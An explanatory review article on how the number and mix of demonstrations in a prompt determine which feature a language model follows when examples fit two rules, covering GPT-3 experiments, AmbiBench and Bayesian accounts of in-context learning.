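# How the number and mix of examples in a prompt decide which feature a language model follows

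## What is a language model choosing between when its examples fit two rules?

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning. The user writes out some labelled inputs, called demonstrations, then adds a new input without a label and takes the model's next word as its answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a simple example. After a dozen lines in which "foo" follows pleasant sentences and "bar" follows complaints, a model answers "bar" to a new complaint, although nothing in its training linked either word to either kind of sentence.

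The demonstrations in a prompt often fit more than one rule. Suppose every demonstration labelled 1 is a positive film review and every one labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review. Sentiment and topic each explain the labels perfectly. If the next input is a positive restaurant review, the answer is 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic, and the prompt doesn't show which rule to use. Any preference the model has must come from outside the prompt, chiefly from its training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its leading example, and its experiments are the baseline for most of what follows.

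A feature is a property of an input that could determine its label, such as a review's sentiment or topic. Two features with two values each give four kinds of review.

| Review | Label by sentiment | Label by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, restaurant | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, restaurant | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, film | 0 | 1 |

A positive film review labelled 1 is an ambiguous example because both rules give it that label. The rules give different labels only in the last two rows. If the user means sentiment, a positive restaurant review labelled 1 is a disambiguating example, because the rules disagree on it and its label follows the intended one. The same review labelled 0 is a contradicting example in a prompt whose other examples mostly support sentiment, because its label follows a different rule from the one most of the prompt supports. In a prompt built to teach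 topic, that same review labelled 0 would be disambiguating, so whether an example is contradicting depends on the other examples in the prompt.

Assuming exactly two rules is a simplification. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), which presents a testbed for ambiguous prompts, acknowledges that arbitrarily many tasks may fit the same examples. For instance, if the film reviews are also longer than the restaurant reviews, a model could answer based on length. Experimenters usually name two features in advance and score only those, which is reasonable as long as no third feature is driving the answers.

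### Scoring the preference

A model's default feature is the one it follows when the examples in the prompt fit two features equally well. To find it, an experimenter fills the prompt with such ambiguous examples and then tests the model only on inputs where the two features disagree. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports a similar test of a model with 70 billion parameters, which tended to follow colour over shape. The features were colour words and shape words, and the labels were nonsense words.

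Si and colleagues score the result as follows. Let $h(x)$ be the label that a feature assigns to input $x$, let $f(x)$ be the model's answer, and let $D_{\text{test}}$ be the set of test inputs. Then

$$\text{feature accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the answer matches the feature and 0 otherwise, so feature accuracy is the share of test inputs on which they match. Since there are two labels and the features give different ones for every test input, each answer matches exactly one feature, and the two accuracies add up to 100%.

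Even when the two features disagree on every test input, 50% is a neutral score only if the test set is balanced, with equal numbers of each kind of disagreement. Suppose that 900 of 1,200 test inputs were positive restaurant reviews and 300 were negative film reviews. A model that answered 1 regardless of the text would score 75% on sentiment. With 600 of each, it would score 50% on both features.

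Even then, a feature accuracy of 50% shows only that the model has no net preference. A model that guesses gets 50%, and so does one that follows sentiment on half the inputs and topic on the rest. At 100%, the measure can't distinguish a weak preference from a strong one, because it records only the more probable label for each input. If one model gives the sentiment label a probability of 55% on every test input and another gives it 99.9%, both score 100%. Assuming each answer comes from one of the two rules, their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two rules' probabilities, which is zero when they are equally likely) are about 0.2 and 6.9. The second model would probably need far more evidence to change its answer, but feature accuracy doesn't show this difference.

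### The 2023 baseline

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: davinci, the base model, and text-davinci-002, which had gone through instruction tuning, or further training on following written instructions. Each prompt held 16 ambiguous examples in random order, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0. The researchers used bare digits so that the labels would give no hint of the task, and they calibrated the label probabilities to offset any general bias towards one digit.

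For each pair of features, they sampled three sets of demonstrations and averaged the results over 1,200 balanced test inputs. With that many inputs, the sampling error from the test set is at most about 1.4 percentage points. Using only three sets of demonstrations is the weaker part of the design, because a model's answers can change a good deal depending on which examples it sees.

The features came from four tasks, and in each the dataset's own label competed with a series of rivals:

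- Sentiment of a review, against its source (film or restaurant site), length, final punctuation mark, capitals, or a word such as "food".
- Toxicity of an online comment, against the social group it mentions, its length, or its capitals.
- Entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another, against genre, relative length, negation words, or overlap in vocabulary.
- The yes-or-no answer to a question about a passage, against the question word, the form of the question, the passage's length, or overlap in vocabulary.

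Si and colleagues call the dataset's own label the "default feature" whichever way a model leans. In the sense defined above, the default belongs to the model, and it may well be one of the rivals. The averages for the dataset's own label were these:

| Task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity classification | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Natural language inference | 31.9% | 66.1% |
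| Question answering | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models strongly favored sentiment over length or final punctuation, following it on more than 98% of test inputs. When sentiment competed with topic, as in the opening example, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment on 92.4% of inputs, but davinci did so on only 56.1%, which is close to an even split. A default therefore depends on both the model and the pair of features, so "GPT-3 prefers sentiment" is too broad a description.

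On toxicity, Si and colleagues saw no clear preference. For text-davinci-002, this holds against each competing feature, with scores between 42.0% and 50.9%. The average for davinci hides two preferences. It followed capitalization on 67.6% of inputs and length on 63.4% when those were the competing features, but stayed within about three points of 50% when the competing feature was a social group. A score near 50% could also mean that the model learned neither feature from its sixteen examples. Feature accuracy cannot distinguish that case from a real lack of preference. Testing on inputs where both rules give the same label would help, since a model that had learned either rule should do well there.

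The two models had opposite defaults on inference and question answering, and here too some rival features had a stronger pull than others. On inference, davinci followed genre over entailment on 88.5% of inputs and vocabulary overlap on 69.5%. It was nearly even when the rival was relative length, and slightly favoured entailment (58.1%) over negation words. The inference average counts genre twice, once for government texts against fiction and once for government texts against telephone conversations, so most of davinci's apparent bias against entailment was a bias towards genre. The reversal was more consistent on question answering, where davinci followed the rival on 59% to 66% of inputs in every pairing and text-davinci-002 followed the answer on 68% to 80%.

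Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison does not establish that the tuning caused the reversal.

Researchers can no longer rerun these tests through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI announced that it would withdraw both models from it on 4 January 2024. Later work has used the same design with other models. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fit two Boolean functions (rules over true-or-false inputs) equally well, one simpler than the other. On inputs where the two functions gave different outputs, GPT-4's answers matched the simpler one.

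*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports the most lopsided result, from a task using lists of numbers. When the demonstrations paired [2, 5] with 2 and [4, 3] with 4, which fits both "take the first number" and "take the even number", the model's accuracy on the even-number rule was 0%. Accuracy was 94% with the same number of demonstrations when they included pairs such as [3, 4] and 4, which rule out "take the first number". A model can therefore score zero on a rule when the examples also fit another one, yet be able to apply it when the examples rule the other one out.

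### What "more examples" can mean

The number-list experiment changed the kind of demonstration but kept the number fixed. In many experiments the number also changes, and "more examples" can then mean any of three quantities: the total number of demonstrations, the number that disambiguate, or the mixing ratio, which is the share of demonstrations that are of a particular kind (disambiguating in some experiments, contradicting in others).

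Si and colleagues' baseline prompt has 16 examples, none of which disambiguates between the two rules. Replacing half of them with disambiguating examples gives eight, a ratio of one half. Adding 16 more ambiguous examples to that mixed prompt keeps the number of disambiguating examples at eight but lowers the ratio to a quarter. Doubling the mixed prompt instead raises the number to 16 and keeps the ratio at one half. Any two of the total, the number of disambiguating examples and their ratio fix the third, so none of them can be varied alone. If an experiment starts from an empty prompt and adds only disambiguating examples, their number and the total rise together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

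*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives direct evidence that the kind of examples in a prompt matters even when their number is fixed. It tested two Qwen models on completing pairs, such as a country and its designated sport, from two, four or eight examples. The examples came either from an ambiguous pool or from one that identified the task. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying pool, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose.

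The total number of examples can still change a model's behaviour when none of them distinguishes between the two rules. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used the longest inputs of one class and the shortest of the other as demonstrations, so that length predicted the label about as well as the real task did. Five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters then did worse on test inputs whose length did not match that of their class in the prompt. The bias generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and typically strengthened with more, up to the maximum tested, 32, even though the added demonstrations did not favour length over the real task. Part of this growth may occur because a model with two or four examples has not yet picked up any rule.

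A dose-response curve plots feature accuracy, or the probability of following a rule, against the number or share of supporting examples. Its crossover point is the number of demonstrations at which the model becomes more likely to follow the new rule than its default. A crossover at eight supporting examples is hard to interpret without knowing whether the prompt contained eight examples in total or sixty-four. The range of example counts also matters, since few-shot prompts hold up to a few dozen demonstrations and many-shot prompts hold many dozens to thousands.

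### Choosing a feature and relearning a word

A different kind of test keeps the feature fixed and changes what the label words mean. It uses flipped labels, which are swapped or permuted against their ordinary meaning, such as "negative" for praise. In the prompts of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), an instruction at the top asks for the sentiment of a review, so the feature is clear. The flipped examples instead conflict with the ordinary meanings of POS and NEG, two of the familiar label words that the title calls anchors. Models usually do significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, according to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023).

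The resistance has a different source in each test. When the labels are digits, a bias toward sentiment over punctuation must come from how the model processes the reviews. When the labels are flipped, the words "positive" and "negative" themselves also influence the answer. Gao and Gao found a similar division inside models with a few billion parameters. When the labels were ordinary words, the components that retrieve labels from the demonstrations carried the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations, and the part that followed word meaning lay outside those components.

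A model can accept new meanings for its labels and still follow its default feature. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of text-davinci-002 against the ordinary labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label in the prompt was flipped, which means that it had largely adopted the reversed meanings. Yet when Si and colleagues had half of the demonstrations support final punctuation, the same model still went by sentiment on 98.0% of test inputs. The comparison is not controlled, because Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations, all flipped, and averaged over several datasets, while Si and colleagues used 16 demonstrations, half of them disambiguating. Still, the results are enough to show that we can't infer that a model will give up its default feature from the fact that it accepts new meanings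 for its labels.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, draw a related distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. They separate task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and applies what it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a mapping not seen in pretraining. Adopting flipped labels requires task learning. Choosing between sentiment and topic might involve either process, because sentiment and topic are both familiar ways to sort reviews.

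Ordinary label words can also combine the two tests by accident. Suppose a user wants reviews sorted by topic and labels films "positive" and restaurants "negative". A glowing restaurant review labelled "negative" then fits the topic rule but not the sentiment rule, and it is also a flipped sentiment label. If the model answers "positive" to the next glowing restaurant review, it may be following sentiment as the feature or relying on the usual meaning of the word, and the answer is the same either way. Using digits or invented words as labels removes the second possibility.

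## How many examples does it take to pick out the intended feature?

If every label is correct, one disambiguating example is enough. In the earlier prompt of film and restaurant reviews, a single positive restaurant review labelled 1 lets a learner rule out topic. More examples of the same sort would add no information.

How soon such an example appears depends on how the user picks the examples. Suppose the user picks them at random from a pool in which sentiment and topic vary independently and each value is equally common. Suppose also that the learner doesn't know at the start which label goes with which value, as with bare digits. The first example then cannot separate the two features: a positive film review labelled 1 might mean that positive reviews get a 1, or that film reviews do. Every later review either keeps the pairing of the first one (positive with film, negative with restaurant)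 or breaks it. If it keeps the pairing, both features predict the same label and both survive. If it breaks the pairing, one of them drops out. Each happens half of the time, so the chance that both features are still standing after $n$ examples is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

which is 1/16 at $n = 5$. On average, the third example settles the matter. A learner that knew the meaning of the labels in advance could use the first example as well, and its figure at $n = 5$ would be 1/32.

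AmbiBench, the testbed from *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, appears to sample its items in this way. Each sentence has two features, each with two possible values, such as a human or an animal in an indoor or an outdoor place. Tamkin and colleagues gave each value a probability of one half and randomized which of the letters X and Y went with it. They don't explicitly say that the two features are chosen independently, but they describe a random choice for each and no grouping of values, so the formula should hold. The chance that a prompt is still ambiguous after 20 examples would then be 1 in 524,288, which fits their description of a 20-example prompt as "almost certainly unambiguous".

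This result depends heavily on the features being independent. If 90% of the reviews in the pool were either positive film reviews or negative restaurant reviews, the chance that both features survive $n$ examples would be $0.9^n + 0.1^n$. That chance is still 59% after five examples and takes 27 to fall below 1/16. Adding more candidate features matters much less. With 999 independent rivals instead of one, the expected number of surviving rivals is $999/2^{n-1}$, which falls to about 1/16 at 15 examples.

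### Adding a prior and noisy labels

A learner may also start with a preference, and it may allow for some labels being wrong. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, covers both. Let $R$ be the intended rule and $D$ the default, and let the prompt contain inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Assume that labels are independent of one another once the rule is fixed, and that neither rule has any bearing on which inputs appear. Then

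$$\log\frac{P(R \mid \text{prompt})}{P(D \mid \text{prompt})} = \log\frac{P(R)}{P(D)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, R)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, D)}$$

The left side is the log-odds after reading the prompt. The first term on the right is the prior, or the preference before any examples, and each example adds one term.

Suppose that under either rule a label comes out wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. On an ambiguous example both rules give the observed label the same probability. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the example adds nothing. On a disambiguating example the intended rule gives the label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and the default gives it $\varepsilon$, so the example adds a fixed amount

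$$w = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

A learner that starts with log-odds $L_0$ has log-odds $L_0 + kw$ after $k$ disambiguating examples. The crossover point is the smallest $k$ that makes the log-odds positive.

Take a learner that starts at 99 to 1 against the intended feature, or log-odds of −4.6. If each disambiguating example favours the intended feature 9 to 1 ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), it adds 2.2 and three examples are enough. If each favours it only 3 to 2 ($\varepsilon = 0.4$), it adds 0.41 and the learner needs twelve. The probability of the intended feature rises as follows:

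| Disambiguating examples | Each favours it 9 to 1 | Each favours it 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 46.6% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 56.7% |
| 23 | over 99.9% | 99.1% |

A language model in effect treats labels as wrong at rate $\varepsilon$, which need not match the real error rate in the prompt. The model may therefore move slowly toward the intended feature even when every label is correct. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the weight $w$ is infinite, so a single example was enough in the noiseless case for any nonzero prior.

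A crossover point alone does not distinguish a strong default from weak evidence. A crossover at twelve examples could come from the 3-to-2 learner in the table, or from a learner that gets 9-to-1 evidence from each example but starts with odds between 31 billion and 282 billion to 1 against the intended feature. The steepness of the dose-response curve would tell them apart, because the second learner's transition would span two or three examples, while the first's would span a couple of dozen.

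The formula depends on the number of disambiguating examples, $k$, but not on the total number of examples, so four disambiguating examples move this learner equally far in a prompt of four and in a prompt of forty. Their share matters only when examples are sampled at random, because it affects how many of them the prompt is likely to contain. The twentieth disambiguating example also counts as much as the first in the formula, whereas in a real model the evidence may grow more slowly than the number of examples.

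The claim that ambiguous examples add nothing holds only if the learner assumes a fixed error rate. If it has to estimate that rate, ambiguous examples help by showing whether the labels follow any rule reliably. Suppose the learner starts out treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After $m$ ambiguous examples whose labels fit both rules, one disambiguating example favours the intended rule by $m+1$ to 1. That is 9 to 1 after eight ambiguous examples, and 1 to 1, or no evidence, after none. In this version, padding a prompt with ambiguous examples makes the disambiguating ones stronger evidence. Neither version predicts that padding would push a learner back towards its default.

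### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) make the case for expecting a language model to behave anything like this. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way.

Xie and colleagues start from pretraining, where each document usually keeps to one subject and format. To predict the next words well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, a hidden property they call a concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", the biography concept becomes likely and the model continues with "Polish". In a blog post on the theory, Stanford AI Lab describes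 this as "locating" a concept the model has already acquired.

In the theory, the model's prediction is an average over all concepts $\theta$, each with a weight. Leaving aside factors that do not build up with the number of examples, that weight is proportional to

$$p(\theta)\, e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the concept's prior and $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between $\theta$ and the concept that generated the prompt. The logarithm of this weight is $\log p(\theta) + n\,r_n(\theta)$. Like the log-odds above, it is a starting preference plus an amount for each example. If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, the weights of those concepts shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and the right concept dominates.

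The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. No ordinary biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such join adds error to the evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions still become optimal as the number of examples goes to infinity, provided that for every wrong concept $\theta$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

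In this formula, $k$ is the length of an example in tokens (words or pieces of words), not the number of disambiguating examples. The left side adds up how much the predictions of the right concept $\theta^*$ and the wrong one differ at each token. The right side bounds the error from the start of each example and from the separators between examples. So each example has to provide more signal than is lost where examples join, and longer examples provide more.

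This result holds as the number of examples grows without bound, so it doesn't establish how many a given model needs. It also requires the intended concept to be among those that generated the pretraining data. If it isn't, its prior probability is zero, and no number of examples can raise it.

Xie and colleagues' theory also treats ambiguous examples differently from the two-rule arithmetic, which counted only labels as evidence. In their theory the inputs count too, because a concept affects which texts are likely to appear together. A prompt that mixes film and restaurant reviews might look more like a page sorted by topic than one sorted by sentiment, even when every label fits both rules. An ambiguous example can therefore favour one rule, though presumably by less than a disambiguating example would.

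To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model (a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each). They trained small models on about 10 million tokens of it, then gave them prompts with 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Accuracy stayed flat when the training data had only one concept, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

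The correct answer was always the most probable next token, so a learner that had fully identified the concept would have made no mistakes, but the trained models did make them. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with four layers got 60.2% right and one with 16 layers got 84.7%. With a vocabulary of 150, the same two sizes reached 92.8% and 98.1%. The order of the examples also affected accuracy, although it makes no difference in the log-odds sum above. For prompts of four examples, the researchers tried all 24 orderings of each set, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orderings of the same examples. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format was a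 distraction at first.

These models had at most 115 million parameters, and their training data came from the same process that the theory assumes. If they only approximate Bayesian inference, we have little reason to expect a large commercial model to follow the formula exactly. The formula is more useful as a benchmark for identifying departures that need explaining. Later work has loosened some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes one extension that bounds the error by $\log(N)/\tau$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a context of length $\tau$. Adding candidate tasks then raises the bound only logarithmically, much as 999 rival features required ten more examples than one rival did.

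### AmbiBench: models, people and an oracle

AmbiBench compared language models with an ideal learner directly. Its six features come in three fixed pairs:

- Whether the subject of the sentence is a human or an animal, and whether the place is indoors or outdoors.
- Whether the sentence mentions a religious or a secular leader, and whether its pronoun is "he" or "she".
- Whether the subject is a proper noun, and whether the sentence contains a negation.

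The sentences come from templates, such as "The duck is in the canyon". For each prompt, a program picked one feature of a pair as the intended one and kept it fixed throughout. The instruction at the top gave the output format but not the category. Each prompt contained 20 sentences, and each model received 720 prompts in two layouts. Tamkin and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to each label given the sentences before it, so a single prompt showed how these probabilities changed as the number of examples grew from zero to 19.

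The 96 human participants, 16 for each feature, came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each worked through one set of 20 sentences, typing X or Y and then seeing the correct answer. Nobody did a second set, so they couldn't carry over what they had learned, just as a model starts each prompt afresh.

The third item in the comparison was a calculation, which the researchers call a Bayesian oracle. It assumes perfect accuracy once the examples have identified the feature and chance accuracy until then. Under the sampling scheme above, its expected accuracy after $n$ examples is $1 - 2^{-n}$. An ideal learner could do slightly better, because while two features still fit the examples, they give the same answer for half of the possible next sentences, and the learner can get those right. That raises the expected accuracy to $1 - 2^{-(n+1)}$.

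| Examples seen | Chance that both features survive | Oracle as described | Ideal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 99.8% or more | over 99.9% |

Every model performed considerably worse than the oracle and, if the oracle worked as described, fell slightly further short of the best possible performance. The best models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models trained with human feedback, and both outperformed the human participants. The participants did about as well as OpenAI's curie, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and AI21's J1-Jumbo, which has 178 billion.

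The smaller curie model reliably beat davinci, which has 175 billion parameters, so size alone did not explain the ranking. Training with human feedback made the curie-sized model worse and the davinci-sized model much better. But OpenAI had not released the training data or parameter counts of the feedback-trained versions, so they may differ from the originals in other ways. Two models that other groups had trained on large collections of instructions also did poorly. T0++ was near chance in the one layout where it gave valid answers, and Flan-T5, added in the conference version of *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, did worse than curie and J1-Jumbo.

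By the end of a prompt, even the smallest models put their probability on X or Y, so misunderstanding the answer format can't explain most of the shortfall. A strong default feature could explain it, as could giving too little weight to each example. About half of AmbiBench's sentences are disambiguating, so the 9-to-1 learner from the worked example would switch to the intended feature after about six sentences and the 3-to-2 learner after about 24. The 3-to-2 learner would still be following its default when the experiment ended, although it would have switched with more examples.

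Tamkin and colleagues warn against reading their comparison with humans as evidence of "superhuman performance". Their participants were one sample from one population, and some may have been tired or distracted by the end of 20 sentences. Participants also needed extra instructions, because people in pilot runs had quit in confusion. The researchers saw no sign of bots or random guessing, though, and most people spent four to eight minutes on the task. Because there were only 96 participants, the standard error of the average human accuracy at any one position is up to about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for a model tested on 720 prompts.

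People appear to have defaults too. In a separate test, participants saw two ambiguous examples and then a sentence on which the two features disagreed. Without an informative instruction, they mostly scored around 50%, as expected, but they scored 100% when negation was the intended feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation may stand out to people in a way that it doesn't to models. Only 51 people took this test, eight or nine per feature, so the result is suggestive at best. It does show a problem with using the human average as a benchmark, because a person who happens to favour the intended feature needs no examples to get it right.

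A smaller experiment in the same work tested a single disambiguating example in a more practical setting. The prompt showed text-davinci-002 two commands that created storage space on Amazon's cloud service. Both were for people with Japanese names and used a data centre region in Japan, so the region could have been a fixed choice or could have depended on the name. Given a customer with a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes switched. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones.

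The researchers then added one example in which a customer of the same national origin as the test names also got the Japanese region. The model became nearly perfect on other names of that origin, which is close to what the noiseless learner would do. But because the added name and the test names always shared an origin, this result doesn't show whether the model stopped using names altogether or learned only that, say, Greek names also get the Japanese region.

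### Training a model to use ambiguous examples

Tamkin and colleagues suggested that training might explain the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002. OpenAI's researchers had reported that some of their human feedback data combined instructions with a few examples. Tamkin and colleagues guessed that some of those instructions were ambiguous, which would have given text-davinci-002 practice in using examples to work out what an instruction meant.

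They tested the idea by fine-tuning davinci, which means training it further on a small set of new data. The set held 272 AmbiBench prompts, 68 for each of four features, with 4 to 20 examples per prompt. They then tested the model on 240 prompts built on the remaining pair of features, which were not used in fine-tuning, and repeated the procedure until each pair had been used as the test.

After fine-tuning, the model matched text-davinci-002 in all three rounds. Over the first eight examples, it appeared to do better and come closer to the oracle.

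A control group of models was fine-tuned on prompts that used the same kinds of sentence but varied only one feature within each prompt. For example, if the place determined the label, the sentences might switch between indoors and outdoors while every subject was human. These models did not improve at all, so practice with the sentences, letters and layout does not explain the improvement in the other fine-tuned models.

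One plausible explanation is that a model can solve the control prompts by copying the label of the most similar earlier sentence. When only the place varies, any earlier indoor sentence has the right label for a new indoor sentence. That shortcut fails when both features vary, because the most similar sentence may match on the wrong feature. To predict the labels in the ambiguous prompts, a model has to track which feature the labels follow. Fine-tuning could hardly have given davinci a preference for the test features, since they never varied during its fine-tuning. It more likely raised the weight $w$ that the model gives to each disambiguating example in the log-odds.

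How far this skill extends is less clear. The test features were new, but the prompts still used short template sentences, two binary features and the letters X and Y, so the model may have learned something specific to puzzles of this form. The experiment is also only indirect evidence for the guess about text-davinci-002. It shows that ambiguous examples can produce such an improvement, but not that OpenAI's data contained enough of them.

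Models could not always name the feature they had picked out. When the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category after 20 examples, the models sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four features. Testing a model on inputs where the possible rules lead to different answers is therefore a better way to learn which rule it follows than asking it.

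All of these results are dated, since they concern models from 2022 and earlier. A brief search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of current models on the same kind of task, with two competing features and a growing number of examples. The Qwen experiment in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* comes close, but it stops at eight examples and compares pools of examples, not features.

Recent work on ambiguity mostly tests whether a model can recognize an ambiguous sentence, which is a different skill from the one AmbiBench tests. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that models could not do this robustly when asked directly, but simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could, sometimes with over 90% accuracy. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) also asks models whether a sentence is ambiguous. Both papers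 tell the model what the task is, whereas AmbiBench gives it plain sentences and leaves it uncertain what the user wants done with them.

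## What happens when only some of the examples tell the two rules apart?

Many prompts are partly ambiguous. For example, only a few of a user's sixteen labelled reviews might separate sentiment from topic. An ideal learner with a fixed error rate would use only those few to choose between the rules. Si and colleagues tested how GPT-3 handles such prompts by replacing eight of the sixteen ambiguous examples in their baseline prompts with disambiguating ones.

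In some prompts, the eight new examples supported the dataset's own label, such as entailment, and in others they supported its rival, such as genre. The first group excluded sentiment analysis because both models already favoured sentiment.

They also tried three changes that left all sixteen examples ambiguous. The first replaced the labels 1 and 0 with words related to the intended feature, such as "short" and "long". The second began the prompt with an instruction that named the feature. The third added a templated explanation to every example, such as that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. The table gives the average accuracy on the intended feature with no change, then the gain or loss from each change in percentage points.

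| Change to the prompt | davinci, toward dataset label | text-davinci-002, toward dataset label | davinci, toward rival | text-davinci-002, toward rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Eight disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |

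When eight examples supported the rival feature, text-davinci-002 scored about 52%, which on average is no preference, and davinci scored about 66%. Every label in these prompts was correct, so a noiseless learner would have scored 100%.

### What a score near 50% can mean

When half of the sixteen examples are disambiguating, the unintended feature matches only eight labels, which is no better than chance. The labels would be effectively random for a model that could detect only that feature, so its accuracy would drift to about 50% on both features. An increase from 30% to 50% can therefore happen because the examples weakened the default, even if the model never learned the intended feature.

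This may be what happened to davinci when the examples supported the dataset's own label. On inference and toxicity, its nine scores started between 11.5% and 58.1% and all ended between 49.7% and 54.9%. Its accuracy on entailment fell from 58.1% to 49.7% when negation words were the rival feature. If the model had been learning to judge entailment, the examples should not have lowered that score.

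The 52% for text-davinci-002 has a different explanation. It is an average of very large and very small effects. The results for sentiment analysis show the range. The figures are accuracy on the rival feature before and after the eight examples.

| Rival to sentiment | davinci, before | davinci, after | text-davinci-002, before | text-davinci-002, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (film or restaurant site) | 43.9% | 99.7% | 7.6% | 99.3% |
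| Capitals | 8.0% | 56.5% | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| A particular word | 4.5% | 36.8% | 2.2% | 34.3% |
| Length | 1.6% | 64.8% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Final punctuation | 1.7% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Eight examples almost completely reversed text-davinci-002's preference for sentiment over source, but barely changed its preference for sentiment over punctuation. On length, the two models started within 0.2 points of each other and ended 41 points apart. Text-davinci-002 may have started with a much stronger preference for sentiment, which feature accuracy would not show.

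The punctuation result also casts doubt on whether the labels were neutral. If the eight new examples were balanced between 1 and 0, as the original sixteen were, then half of the positive reviews in the prompt were labeled 1 and half were labeled 0, so the labels gave the model no reason to connect 1 with positive sentiment. Yet its answers on the test reviews matched "1 for positive, 0 for negative" 98% of the time. Most likely, text-davinci-002 associated 1 with "positive" before it read the examples. At least for sentiment, digits may carry some of the same prior meaning as ordinary label words.

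### Why naming a feature can work better than demonstrating it

All three other changes moved text-davinci-002 further toward the rival features than eight disambiguating examples did, even though they added no new labeled examples. An instruction helps because the model doesn't have to find the feature itself. A review has many properties, so even when eight examples rule out sentiment, the model still has to work out that the labels follow the final punctuation mark. In Bayesian terms, an instruction directly raises the prior of the intended rule.

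The explanations mention the feature sixteen times and give its value for each example. They may also change how the model reaches its answer. Each explanation comes before the label, and the prompt ends with the test input alone, so the model presumably writes its own explanation first and would have to state the feature's value before choosing a label.

This advantage depends on the model. For davinci, which had no instruction tuning, an instruction lowered the average accuracy on rival features by 2.4 points, and disambiguating examples worked best. Even text-davinci-002 gained more from the examples than from label words or explanations when the intended feature was the dataset's own label. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing tasks the model already knows, which would explain why naming the intended feature can help more than adding examples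 that demonstrate it.

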